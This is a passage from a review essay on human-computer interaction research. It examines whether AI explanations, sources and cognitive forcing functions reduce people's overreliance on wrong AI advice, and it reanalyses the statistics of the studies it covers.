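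More knowledge of AI would not necessarily fix the problem. In the antidepressant study, clinicians who rated themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves "extremely familiar". But greater familiarity went with slightly lower accuracy (r = −0.19) and slightly higher confidence (r = 0.13). Since two-thirds of the recommendations were correct, people who reject nearly all of them avoid overreliance but severely underrely on the AI.

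Gaube and colleagues found the opposite association: people who rated their own knowledge of AI higher were more accurate. But all the advice in their study was correct, so people who felt knowledgeable simply accepted more of it. The two studies don't show that knowing about AI helps people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

The ratings may not measure knowledge well either. A fifth of the clinicians surveyed by Jacobs and colleagues in 2019 called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning, which seems high for a group of mostly psychiatrists. Most participants in the think-aloud study by Chen and colleagues did have experience with machine learning, but the group still accepted most of the wrong income predictions that came with feature-based explanations.

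## Whether written explanations from language models repeat the effect

Heatmaps and feature weights make little sense to people who don't know roughly how a classifier works. A language model's explanations are written in ordinary sentences that anyone can follow. This could help people catch the model's mistakes, but it could also make the mistakes more convincing.

Language models can write a fluent case for almost any answer, which is one reason for concern. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT why the right answer to each of 12 factual questions was right, and then why the wrong answer was right. They got a usable paragraph for each answer to every question.

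The text also may not describe how the model reached its answer, though many readers assume it does. Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT. Nine believed its responses explained, at least partly accurately, how it had reached its answers, while three who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected the idea.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed some participants explanations that a second model had written after the first had answered. Participants rated these explanations 83% of the time as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. The text that the first model had generated before its answer got the same rating 56.5% of the time.

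Written explanations often contain claims that a reader can check. When ChatGPT defended the wrong answer that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, it gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. A reader who compares the two numbers can see that the answer is wrong.

### Explanations and sources for factual questions

In their preregistered main experiment, Kim and colleagues had 308 US adults from Prolific answer eight questions, each with two possible answers. Each question came with a response from "Theta", supposedly a prototype AI system. The researchers had prepared the responses in 2024 with ChatGPT-4o and Perplexity, an AI search engine.

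Four of Theta's eight answers were right and four were wrong. Within each set of four, one answer came alone, one with a written explanation, one with three clickable sources and one with both. Participants got no feedback and no accuracy figure. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the published averages.

| | Answer alone | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with correct answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
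| Agreement with wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| d′ | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| c | −0.61 | −0.86 | −0.55 | −0.79 |
| Participants' accuracy | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

Explanations raised agreement with both correct and wrong answers. They lowered the response criterion (c) by about 0.25 whether or not sources were present, and changed sensitivity (d′) less, so people mainly became more willing to agree. This is one of the closest matches to what Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021, and it comes from an experiment with a true prediction-only condition.

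The increase in overreliance is less certain than the increase in agreement with correct answers. Without sources, explanations raised agreement with correct answers by 11 points (p = 0.002) and with wrong answers by 4.6 points. Kim and colleagues don't report a separate test of the smaller increase, and a rough calculation suggests that it could be due to chance. But explanations also raised agreement with wrong answers by 8.7 points when sources were present. The two increases for wrong answers average 6.7 points, with an approximate interval of 2 to 11, so explanations probably did increase overreliance in this study.

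When people saw the answer alone, they agreed with wrong answers more often than with correct ones, which is why d′ is negative. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. Much of the agreement with wrong answers therefore came from people who would have given those answers anyway, but this doesn't affect the comparison between answers with and without explanations.

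A bigger problem is that part of the measured effect may come from suspicion of answers without explanations, which people seldom get from real chatbots. Twenty-eight participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, and one found such an answer "too hard to trust". Every participant saw answers with and without explanations, so a missing explanation would have stood out.

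Whether the extra agreement is harmful again depends on how often the AI is right. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would score about 63% with answers alone, 72% with explanations, 69% with sources and 74% with both. Kim and colleagues likewise warn that giving only sources could lower overall accuracy if the model is much more accurate than its users.

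Explanations may also discourage people from asking follow-up questions. Participants wanted to ask one after 65% of wrong answers with no support, compared with 28% of wrong answers with an explanation. A follow-up might have exposed the mistake, but the experiment couldn't test this because participants never saw a reply.

#### Sources

Sources raised agreement with correct answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones, and the difference between these two effects was significant (p = 0.002). This fits the idea that people need something outside the model to check its answers against. *To Believe or Not To Believe* similarly found that passages from a document lowered reliance on the AI, while a written explanation raised it.

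However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, and participants clicked on at least one link in only 26% of the cases where links were available. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so those who did may simply have been more careful. Even they usually gave the wrong answer, although the researchers had found the sources real, relevant and mostly accurate.

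Adding an explanation cancelled most of the benefit of showing sources. People accepted 76.9% of wrong answers when they saw both, about the same as when they saw neither (78.2%). Many chatbots and AI search engines now give both.

#### Contradictions in the text

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, like the one about Brazil, while none of the 12 for correct answers did. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent (p = 0.002). In 19 cases, participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta because it contradicted itself.

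Contradictions are a useful warning sign if they appear only with wrong answers, but the size of their effect is uncertain. The researchers didn't add or remove contradictions. They compared three questions with nine others, so some of the gap could come from the questions themselves. Agreement was also still high, at nearly 70%, when the explanation contradicted its own conclusion.

#### Earlier fact-checking experiments

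*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment that suggested the same danger. In it, 80 crowdworkers checked factual claims with help from either a language model or a search engine, and those using the model relied on it too much when its explanation was wrong. Kim and colleagues note that the study had only 16 people per condition. It also mainly compared explanations with search results, so it provides little evidence about what an explanation adds to a bare verdict from the model.

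*On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2024) also found that wrong verdicts from a language model misled crowd workers. Those workers were less confident when they made mistakes by relying on the model. In the experiment with Theta, by contrast, explanations raised people's confidence even when the answer was wrong (from 4.9 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale when no sources were given).

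### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, got very different results from written explanations on two kinds of reasoning task. One was RAVEN puzzles, in which people choose which of eight panels completes a grid of patterns. The other was logic questions from the LSAT.

In a small first study, 27 people solved RAVEN puzzles in three steps. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when the AI's answer appeared and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence hardly changed when the answer appeared, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation (p = 0.010). These figures combine the two kinds of explanation, so they don't show the effect of written text alone.

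#### The RAVEN experiment

The next experiment randomly assigned 100 people to five groups of 20. Each person solved ten puzzles, and in the four groups with AI help, the AI was right on six. People without AI got 24.6% right, while the groups with AI help averaged between 53.5% and 60.5%. No form of support led to significantly higher accuracy than the prediction alone.

People who saw written explanations agreed with 84.2% of the AI's correct predictions but corrected only 16.2% of its errors by choosing the right answer. People who saw the probability that the AI assigned to each option agreed with 75.8% of the correct predictions and corrected 37.5% of the errors. The difference in correction rates across the four groups was not significant (p = 0.055), so this is not strong evidence that written explanations hide mistakes.

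A study with groups of 20 can reliably detect only very large differences, and Cohen and colleagues report no power analysis. Picking out the highest and lowest of four groups after seeing the results is also misleading, because the difference between them will tend to exaggerate any real effect.

The two groups also had different AIs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model, supplied the answers and the written explanations. The probabilities came from DCNet, a separate neural network. The researchers chose each group's ten puzzles so that the AI would be right on exactly six, and the four errors may therefore have been on different puzzles. If DCNet's errors were on easier puzzles, people would have recovered from them more often regardless of the display.

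A list of probabilities also shows people which answer to try next if they doubt the AI's first one. Someone who reads an argument for one answer and doubts it has to choose among the seven others without a ranking. Probabilities might therefore help people find the right answer without making them any better at noticing that the AI is wrong.

One version of the paper refers to a "persuasion paradox" and concludes that written explanations sometimes made people and AI perform worse together. Another concludes only that no form of support works best on every task. The second conclusion is better, because neither experiment showed that people were measurably less accurate with written explanations than with the prediction alone.

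#### The LSAT experiment

On the LSAT questions, written explanations did much better. The researchers randomly assigned 80 people to four groups of 20, and each person answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six of them.

| | Prediction only | ChatGPT-5's explanation | Expert's explanation | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with correct predictions | 62.5% | 89.2% | 68.3% | 55.0% |
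| Error recovery | 27.5% | 47.5% | 36.2% | 35.0% |
| Accuracy | 48.5% | 72.5% | 55.5% | 47.0% |

People who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations were significantly more accurate than those in any other group (p < 0.001), and were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. This doesn't establish complementary performance, because nobody answered the LSAT questions without AI.

Most of the 24-point gain over the prediction-only group came from less underreliance. The AI was right on 60% of the questions, so the 26.7-point rise in agreement with correct predictions accounts for 16 points. The 20-point rise in error recovery accounts for the other eight.

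The evidence for better recovery is weaker than Cohen and colleagues report. They describe the difference as highly significant, but their test statistic for recovery is identical to the one for accuracy, which suggests a copying error. A rough test based on the published recovery rates gives p = 0.07 if every decision is treated as independent. Each person made four of these decisions, so the true p-value is probably higher.

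With four options, people can also reject the AI's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one, so low recovery doesn't necessarily mean overreliance. People in the prediction-only group rejected more than a third of the AI's correct answers, so they probably rejected some of its wrong answers too without finding the right one. ChatGPT-5's explanations may have lowered overreliance, or they may have mainly helped people who already doubted the AI find the right answer.

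#### How far this repeats the 2021 experiment

This study reused the expert explanations that Bansal and colleagues had prepared for their LSAT task. When people saw these explanations, they agreed with correct predictions 5.8 points more often and recovered from errors 8.7 points more often than when they saw only the prediction. The result on errors is the opposite of that in the 2021 experiment, where explaining the recommended answer seemed to make people less accurate when the AI was wrong.

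The study doesn't refute the earlier pattern, though. Recovery succeeded in 29 of 80 decisions against 22 of 80, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from about 6 percentage points worse to 23 points better. The study also had a fifth as many people per group, used a different AI and included only four AI errors.

The comparison group also differs. Bansal and colleagues compared explanations with confidence scores, so the closest equivalent in this study is the group that saw probabilities. People who saw expert explanations recovered from errors about as often as that group and agreed with correct predictions 13 points more often. This partial replication shows that the same explanatory text can be tested against a bare prediction, but it is too small to show whether the 2021 result was due to chance.

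Adding ChatGPT-5's explanations to a prediction raised accuracy by 24 points. Vasconcelos and colleagues had argued that written arguments about LSAT questions save no work, but if that were true of such explanations in general, accuracy should not have risen.

They could reply that their argument was about the expert explanations, which helped much less. ChatGPT-5's explanations were probably also easier to use for comparing answers, because the researchers prompted it for one or two sentences on each of the four options and showed the output unedited. When an explanation argues for only one answer, readers have to work out for themselves what is wrong with the others. Comments on every option tell them some of this. So ChatGPT-5's advantage over the expert text may come from covering all the options rather than from better writing. Nobody measured how much effort checking took, so the experiment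 doesn't show which of these possibilities is right.

Cohen and colleagues suggest in one version that written explanations suit logic questions because both are verbal, while visual puzzles require the reader to translate the words back into shapes. This is plausible and fits the maze result, where written directions helped less than a drawn route. But the logic and visual puzzle experiments also used different language models, so they can't show that the type of task made the difference.

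### Reasoning traces, summaries and arguments for both answers

Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of written explanation. They recruited high-school graduates on Prolific to judge whether an AI had correctly solved problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Participants knew enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation, but rarely enough to solve the problem themselves. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

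The study had five groups of 25. The first saw only the answer. The second also saw R1's reasoning trace, the text the model generates before it answers, and the third saw a summary of that trace. The fourth saw an argument for the answer that another model wrote afterwards, and the fifth saw arguments both for and against the answer. The d′ and c columns are calculated from the published rates.

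| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues' figures show that reasoning traces helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw traces accepted almost 15 points more correct answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. The sensitivity measure d′ was slightly higher for traces than for arguments for and against the answer. People who saw summaries also accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and arguments for the answer persuade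 people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Part of the confusion comes from the main measure, "false trust", which is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw no explanation, so every kind of explanation helped by this measure. Yet Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust.

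Only the argument for the answer raised overreliance, by a small 3.8 points. With about 100 decisions on wrong answers in each group, the data are consistent with anything from a 10-point decrease to an 18-point increase. The 7-point drop with two-sided arguments is almost as uncertain. The main text gives no significance tests for these comparisons.

When participants called a reasoning trace helpful, they judged 87% of the answers to be correct, and their judgments were right only 56% of the time. When they called it unhelpful, they judged 36% to be correct and were right 67% of the time. This doesn't prove that the traces misled them, since people may call an explanation helpful because they already believe the answer.

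#### Reading both sides before a conversation

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two-sided arguments in a larger experiment. They wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves. Their 192 participants from Prolific each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. When the researchers had asked the language model these questions directly, it had answered three of the four correctly.

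Participants first answered alone and then questioned the model, a version of GPT-3.5, for as long as they liked. Before the conversation, half read a model-written argument for each possible answer. Both groups could ask the model for its reasons, so the experiment has no prediction-only condition and instead tests what two-sided arguments add to an ordinary conversation.

Final accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them. People didn't improve on their first answers significantly more with the arguments than without them (p = 0.43), and neither group was more accurate than the model alone (75%). In an exploratory analysis, people who read both arguments were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong (p < 0.001). If the whole four-point difference came from those questions, which made up a quarter of the total, the gain on them would be about 16 points.

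That gain may come from people deferring less to the model in general. People who had read both arguments raised the odds they gave to the model's answer by a factor of about three, compared with five for the others. This reduction did not differ measurably between the model's right and wrong answers (p = 0.48). People who had read both arguments also gave worse-calibrated probabilities (p = 0.006), probably because they were less confident in a model that was usually right.

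Still, Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss of accuracy on the questions the model had answered correctly. This finding and the results from the engineering problems and ChatGPT-5's comments on every LSAT option suggest that explanations covering more than one answer are more promising than arguments for a single answer. But the evidence is limited, because none of the three studies has a clear, preregistered finding that such explanations reduce overreliance.

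The model was also less consistently wrong than the design suggests. In 72 cases, people reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had generated arguments for the right answer during the conversation, so people had not resisted wrong advice. In 40 others, they had noticed a contradiction in the model's responses, worked out the right answer by questioning it in different ways, or both.

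A second experiment gave people more time to check the answers, but the results were no better. In it, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and written reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also got a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it (p = 0.19). In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

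Everyone in that experiment saw the written reasoning, so the results can't show whether it caused the misplaced confidence. They do show that people can miss an error even when they have time and are paid to look for it. Recchia and colleagues expect catching contradictions to become less useful with models whose wrong answers are internally consistent.

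## Whether making people think first reduces overreliance

People often ignore information that could show them an AI's mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, most participants never opened a source. Better explanations can't do much for people who don't read them, so some researchers have instead used cognitive forcing functions, such as making people answer or wait before they see the AI's advice.

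### From diagnostic time-outs to AI advice

The technique comes from medicine. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites evidence that diagnostic errors often come from biases and from putting information together badly, rather than a lack of knowledge. Medical training can warn doctors about these biases in advance, whereas a forcing function interrupts them as they make a decision. It may be a checklist, a requirement to rule out an alternative, or a diagnostic time-out (a pause to reconsider before settling on a diagnosis). The paper also cites studies in which these interruptions improved diagnosis more than training did.

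The technique is based on the theory that people make decisions using either System 1, which is fast and automatic and relies on rules of thumb, or System 2, which is slow and deliberate. People use System 1 for most decisions because it takes less effort and usually works.

Buçinca and colleagues think that people form a general impression of how competent an AI is and follow its advice accordingly, instead of weighing each recommendation and its explanation. If so, an interruption should break the habit and get people to use what the explanation contains.

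If they are right, forcing should reduce overreliance, but other accounts predict the same result. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that forcing makes relying on the AI take more effort. People who answer first also can't anchor on advice they haven't seen. An experiment in which forcing reduces overreliance is therefore stronger evidence that the technique works than that the theory is correct.

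### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues analysed answers from 199 US adults on Mechanical Turk. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and replaced it with a similar-tasting ingredient that was low in carbohydrates. They chose both from lists of about ten, so guessing gave them a 10% chance of picking the right ingredient to replace and a 1% chance of getting both choices right.

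A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to replace 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked the high-carbohydrate ingredient and suggested replacing a low-carbohydrate one. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised and gave the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity for each of four substitutes. A reader could therefore catch a mistake by noticing, for example, that the rice was missing from the list.

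The experiment had six conditions:

- no AI
- the suggestion and explanation straight away
- the same, plus the AI's confidence when it was unsure
- the suggestion and explanation only if the participant clicked a button to see them
- an answer from the participant first, then the suggestion and explanation, with a chance to revise
- a 30-second wait, with a message that the AI was processing the image, before the suggestion and explanation

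Each participant worked under two conditions, with 12 scored meals in each. The AI was wrong on three of the 12. Some participants also got one of three exploratory designs, whose results the paper leaves out. The researchers pooled the two conditions that showed an explanation immediately and compared them with the three forcing designs, also pooled.

| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Forcing |
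|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Whole swap right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Whole swap right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | | 64% | 48% |
| Accepted the AI's whole wrong swap | | 30% | 26% |

Forcing people to think first lowered acceptance of the wrong ingredient by 16 points (p = 0.003), and people found the right one more than three times as often. But on the same meals, people without AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% with forcing. Forcing reversed a little less than half of the drop in accuracy caused by the AI's wrong advice.

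For the whole swap, overreliance fell by only four points, which could easily be due to chance. Across all 12 meals, forcing made no significant difference to either measure. According to the abstract, forcing significantly reduced overreliance, but this is true only of the choice of ingredient.

The researchers also excluded 49 of their 260 recruits for repeatedly choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate, so the results leave out the people who were probably paying the least attention.

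#### No suggestion without an explanation

The experiment tests the effect of forcing people to think when the AI explains its suggestions. It can't show whether explanations cause overreliance, because nobody saw a suggestion without one. People who saw an explanation immediately did far worse on cases the AI got wrong than people without AI, but the suggestion alone might have misled them just as badly.

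Later papers sometimes overstate the study's findings. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), who studied forcing in writing tasks, cite it as evidence that explanations may make overreliance worse. They also write that the study reduced overreliance by making people consider why a suggestion might be wrong, but none of its six conditions made people do this.

#### What forcing cost

On five-point scales, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than an immediate explanation (2.95 against 2.64), but they found the task no more difficult (2.84 against 2.86). They also reported slightly lower trust (3.72 against 3.91), though that difference could be due to chance. The study took about 15 minutes, or roughly 35 seconds per meal, so a 30-second delay adds a lot of time.

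Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people liked the most effective designs least. The group averages support this only for ratings of complexity. The other evidence is that people who trusted or liked the system less did better when it was wrong. But they gave these ratings after using it, so people who caught more of its mistakes may have trusted it less as a result.

### Answering first, waiting and asking for advice

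The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, but the experiment had little chance of detecting any but a large difference. The published totals imply about 44 sets of meals per design, each with only three wrong suggestions. Under the earlier assumptions about statistical power, the experiment would reliably detect only a gap of well over 14 points.

In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, which used alien-medicine puzzles, answering first lowered overreliance by 5 points without time pressure and by 15 points with it. Answering first may help most when people are in a hurry, which is when they are least likely to want the extra step. Like the meal experiment, this one had no prediction-only condition.

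The apartment-price studies suggest that answering first might protect people from a misleading explanation, because the formula did no measurable harm in the study where people priced the apartments themselves beforehand. But this comparison is between separate experiments that also differed in other ways.

Committing to an answer first may also lead people to defend it against good advice as well as bad. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people who disagreed with the AI usually rejected its correct advice.

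A gentler way to make people think is to have the AI respond to their reasoning instead of replacing it. In *AI help me think but for myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared an AI that built on people's own reasons for an investment decision with one that made recommendations. The first led to slightly better outcomes, while the second took less mental effort and gave people more new ideas. This is only indirect evidence about overreliance, because better outcomes don't necessarily mean that people accepted wrong advice less often.

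The argument for delaying the AI's answer is that people will form their own view while they wait and then test the answer against it. Buçinca and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Park and colleagues, *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, as support. As its title indicates, that result concerns how well people judged the algorithm rather than how well they made decisions. A delay also can't ensure that people think about the task, since they can spend 30 seconds looking at something else.

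Showing advice only on request may reduce overreliance without making anyone read explanations more carefully, because people who never click the button can't follow wrong advice. People may also click out of habit, in which case the button barely interrupts them. In one of Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments, people clicked nearly every time when no money was at stake.

### Partial explanations

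A partial explanation shows some of the AI's reasons and leaves the reader to work out the rest. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues tested partial explanations in two experiments on Prolific, reported in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Participants saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

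People overrelied less with partial explanations than with none, and least with full ones. Unlike the meal experiment, these experiments had a prediction-only condition, so they directly test whether explanations increase overreliance. A different team conceptually replicated the maze result on two other tasks.

The results are less encouraging for forcing people to think. If people had mainly lacked a push to think, an explanation with a gap should have helped at least as much as a complete one. A simpler interpretation is that each piece of the explanation gave people something to check, and the full version had more pieces. To test the gap's effect, researchers would need to compare the partial explanation with one that contains the same amount of information but looks complete.

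De Jong (2026) adds in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that participants engaged with forcing when they felt able to reason through the problem themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' biography experiment, highlights helped on easy cases but not clearly on hard ones. An interruption gives people time to use what they know, but no new knowledge.

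### Questions about an AI's plan

AI systems increasingly write a plan before producing a long piece of work, so the user has to judge a whole approach instead of a single answer. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether questions about the plan would help users judge it. They gave 214 people from Prolific five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or reorganising the minutes of a meeting. GPT-4o had produced a plan and a draft for each task in advance. Three of the plans contained a deliberate mistake, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

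Participants rated how ready the work was, went through the step for their group, rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. The groups differed in that middle step:

- 45 people chose a step of the plan and identified what the AI had assumed
- 50 people picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed
- 59 people answered both questions
- 60 people just clicked a button to proceed

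The researchers counted it as overreliance when the feedback missed a planted mistake. People who answered the question about assumptions had the lowest rate, and those who answered the what-if question had the highest. This was the only significant difference (p = 0.008), and neither group differed significantly from people who answered no question. The researchers conclude that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively, but the experiment suggests only that it works better than the what-if question, not that either works better than no question.

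Even that difference is less certain than it looks. The published effect size matches a test that treated each person's three judgements as independent, so the true p-value is probably higher. Dropouts may also have made the groups less comparable. The researchers assigned people in rotation, which should have produced groups of about equal size, but only 45 people finished in the group asked the assumptions question, compared with 60 in the group asked no question. If less patient people left, those who remained would look more careful. But 59 people finished in the group asked both questions, so the extra work can't have been the only reason people left.

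Another analysis did account for each person making several judgements, but its published results contradict the raw data. According to those results, the assumptions question more than halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with no question (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). But the four groups are in exactly the reverse of their order in the raw data. Tasks with planted mistakes also appear easier to judge than those without, which is the opposite of what the raw data show.

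Most likely, the model predicted inaccurate feedback and the researchers interpreted it as predicting accurate feedback. If so, the assumptions question did help compared with no question. But this needs confirming before anyone can count the result for or against forcing.

The questions seem to have added little effort, since overall workload did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.39). Participants found the two questions together more helpful than either one alone, although answering both did not measurably improve their feedback.

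### Better judgement or just less acceptance?

A forcing function could lower overreliance simply by making people more sceptical of all advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson tested several interventions on language-model advice in 2025. According to Palod and colleagues, the interventions reduced overreliance but did not improve appropriate reliance. This would happen if people rejected more correct advice as well as more wrong advice.

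Buçinca and colleagues don't report how often people accepted correct advice, but their totals allow an estimate. Nine of every 12 meals came with correct advice. With an immediate explanation, people found the right ingredient on 56% of all meals and on 8% of those where the AI was wrong. If *a* is the share of correct suggestions they accepted, then

0.56 = 0.75*a* + 0.25 × 0.08

so *a* is about 72%. The same calculation gives 67% with forcing. For the whole swap, the estimates are 46% and 41%.

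| Intervention | Compared with | Acceptance of wrong advice | Did people judge advice better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking, answering first or waiting, choice of ingredient (Buçinca and colleagues) | immediate explanation | fell from 64% to 48% | Probably. Acceptance of correct advice fell less, from about 72% to 67% |
| The same, whole swap | immediate explanation | 30% to 26%, not significant | No sign of it. Acceptance of correct advice fell about as much, from about 46% to 41% |
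| Partial explanation (de Jong and colleagues) | no explanation | lower | Unclear, because lower overreliance alone can't show it |
| Question about assumptions (Ghosh and colleagues) | no question | lower, not significant | Possibly. Underreliance was lower too, but not significantly |
| What-if question (Ghosh and colleagues) | no question | higher, not significant | No sign of it |
| Interventions on language-model advice (Bo, Wan and Anderson) | no intervention | lower | No |

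The clearest evidence that making people think first helps them tell good advice from bad comes from the meal experiment. When the choice of ingredient is scored, d′, which measures this ability, rises from about 0.22 to 0.49. When the whole swap is scored, d′ is about 0.42 whether or not people are made to think first. On both measures c rises, which means people were less inclined to accept advice. The intervention can therefore appear to improve judgement or only to increase scepticism, depending on which part of the task researchers score.

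These estimates are rough. The published standard errors suggest that acceptance of correct ingredients could have fallen by as much as 13 points or not at all. With more than two options, d′ also only approximately measures how well people judged the advice. Overall, forcing usually makes people accept wrong advice less often, but the evidence that it makes them better judges comes mostly from one half of one task.

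#### When the trade is worth making

Whether forcing improves decisions again depends on how often the AI is right. People with forcing chose the right ingredient 19 percentage points more often when the AI was wrong, and about 5 points less often when it was right. These effects cancel out when the AI is right about 79% of the time (19/24). In the experiment it was right 75% of the time, so overall accuracy barely changed. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, forcing would lower their accuracy from about 66% to 63%.

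Buçinca and colleagues suggest interrupting people only in the few cases where this would probably improve the decision. By the estimate above, those are the cases where the AI has less than a roughly 79% chance of being right. To find them, the software needs a confidence score accurate enough to separate safer cases from riskier ones, but it doesn't need to detect its own mistakes. The meal experiment didn't test such an interface, so its benefit is still a prediction.

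The calculation also leaves out time. De Jong notes that employers often adopt AI to make decisions faster, and that a tool that slows people down has to compete with faster ones. The benefits of forcing could also fade, because people who see the same prompt every day may learn to click through it, as they do with repeated computer warnings. Most experiments last a single session, which is too short to test this. De Jong also worries that people who reflect only when software prompts them may lose the habit of checking for themselves.

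### Need for cognition

Buçinca and colleagues expected cognitive forcing to help some people more than others. They therefore measured participants' need for cognition (their motivation to think hard) with four items from a standard questionnaire and split them into two groups at the median score.

| | High scorers: immediate explanation, forcing | Low scorers: immediate explanation, forcing |
|---|---|---|
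| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | 77%, 57% | 50%, 37% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8%, 29% | 9%, 26% |
| Whole swap right when the AI was wrong | 2%, 11% | 3%, 6% |
| Right ingredient, all meals | 66%, 68% | 45%, 44% |
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.89, 3.56 | 3.93, 3.93 |

The researchers conclude that forcing mainly benefited high scorers and could therefore widen the gap between high and low scorers. With forcing, high scorers accepted the wrong ingredient significantly less often (p = 0.004) and made a significantly larger share of correct swaps (p = 0.002). Neither change was significant among low scorers.

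However, testing the two groups separately doesn't establish that they differ. Acceptance of the wrong ingredient fell by 20 points among high scorers and by 13 among low scorers. The published standard errors give a rough interval for this seven-point gap, from 15 points in favour of low scorers to 29 in favour of high scorers. Low scorers also improved almost as much as high scorers at finding the right ingredient.

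Surprisingly, the table also shows that with an immediate explanation, high scorers accepted wrong ingredients far more often than low scorers did. Low scorers found the right ingredient about as rarely as high scorers did and made many more mistakes of their own, so they weren't necessarily better at spotting the AI's mistakes. They were also less accurate overall, so some of their disagreement with the AI was probably poor performance on the task.

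Making people think first also lowered high scorers' trust in the system and made them less keen to use it, while low scorers' ratings hardly changed.

#### Has anyone repeated the result?

De Jong and colleagues found that people with a high need for cognition benefited more from AI explanations and performed better. De Jong later described this effect as similar to the one in the meal experiment. The result supports the broader idea that motivated people get more out of explanations. It is at most a conceptual replication of the claim about forcing, because it doesn't show that these people benefit more from a forcing function added to an explanation.

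Ghosh and colleagues also measured need for cognition and report only a marginal association with the accuracy of people's feedback. The direction of that association is uncertain because the analysis seems to have its outcome reversed. An overall association also can't show whether the questions helped high scorers more than low scorers.

Cau and Spano's reanalysis suggested nearly the opposite pattern for feature-based explanations, which seemed to help low scorers and mislead high scorers. That comparison didn't involve forcing and was barely significant, but it is a reason not to assume that people who like thinking always gain more from extra help.

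The original experiment doesn't establish that forcing works better for motivated people, and none of these later studies directly repeats its comparison. The idea is plausible, since an interruption only gives people an opportunity to think, but designers have little basis yet for giving people different interfaces according to their score.

### When is it informative that stopping people helps?

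Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, raised a more basic doubt in a 2022 post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog. She had noticed similar findings in research on misinformation, computer security and AI advice, and was at first disappointed that interrupting people seemed to be all it took. If a pause prevents bad decisions, she argued, researchers were wrong to assume that people had been deciding deliberately. The harder problems are probably those in which people think carefully but start from mistaken beliefs.

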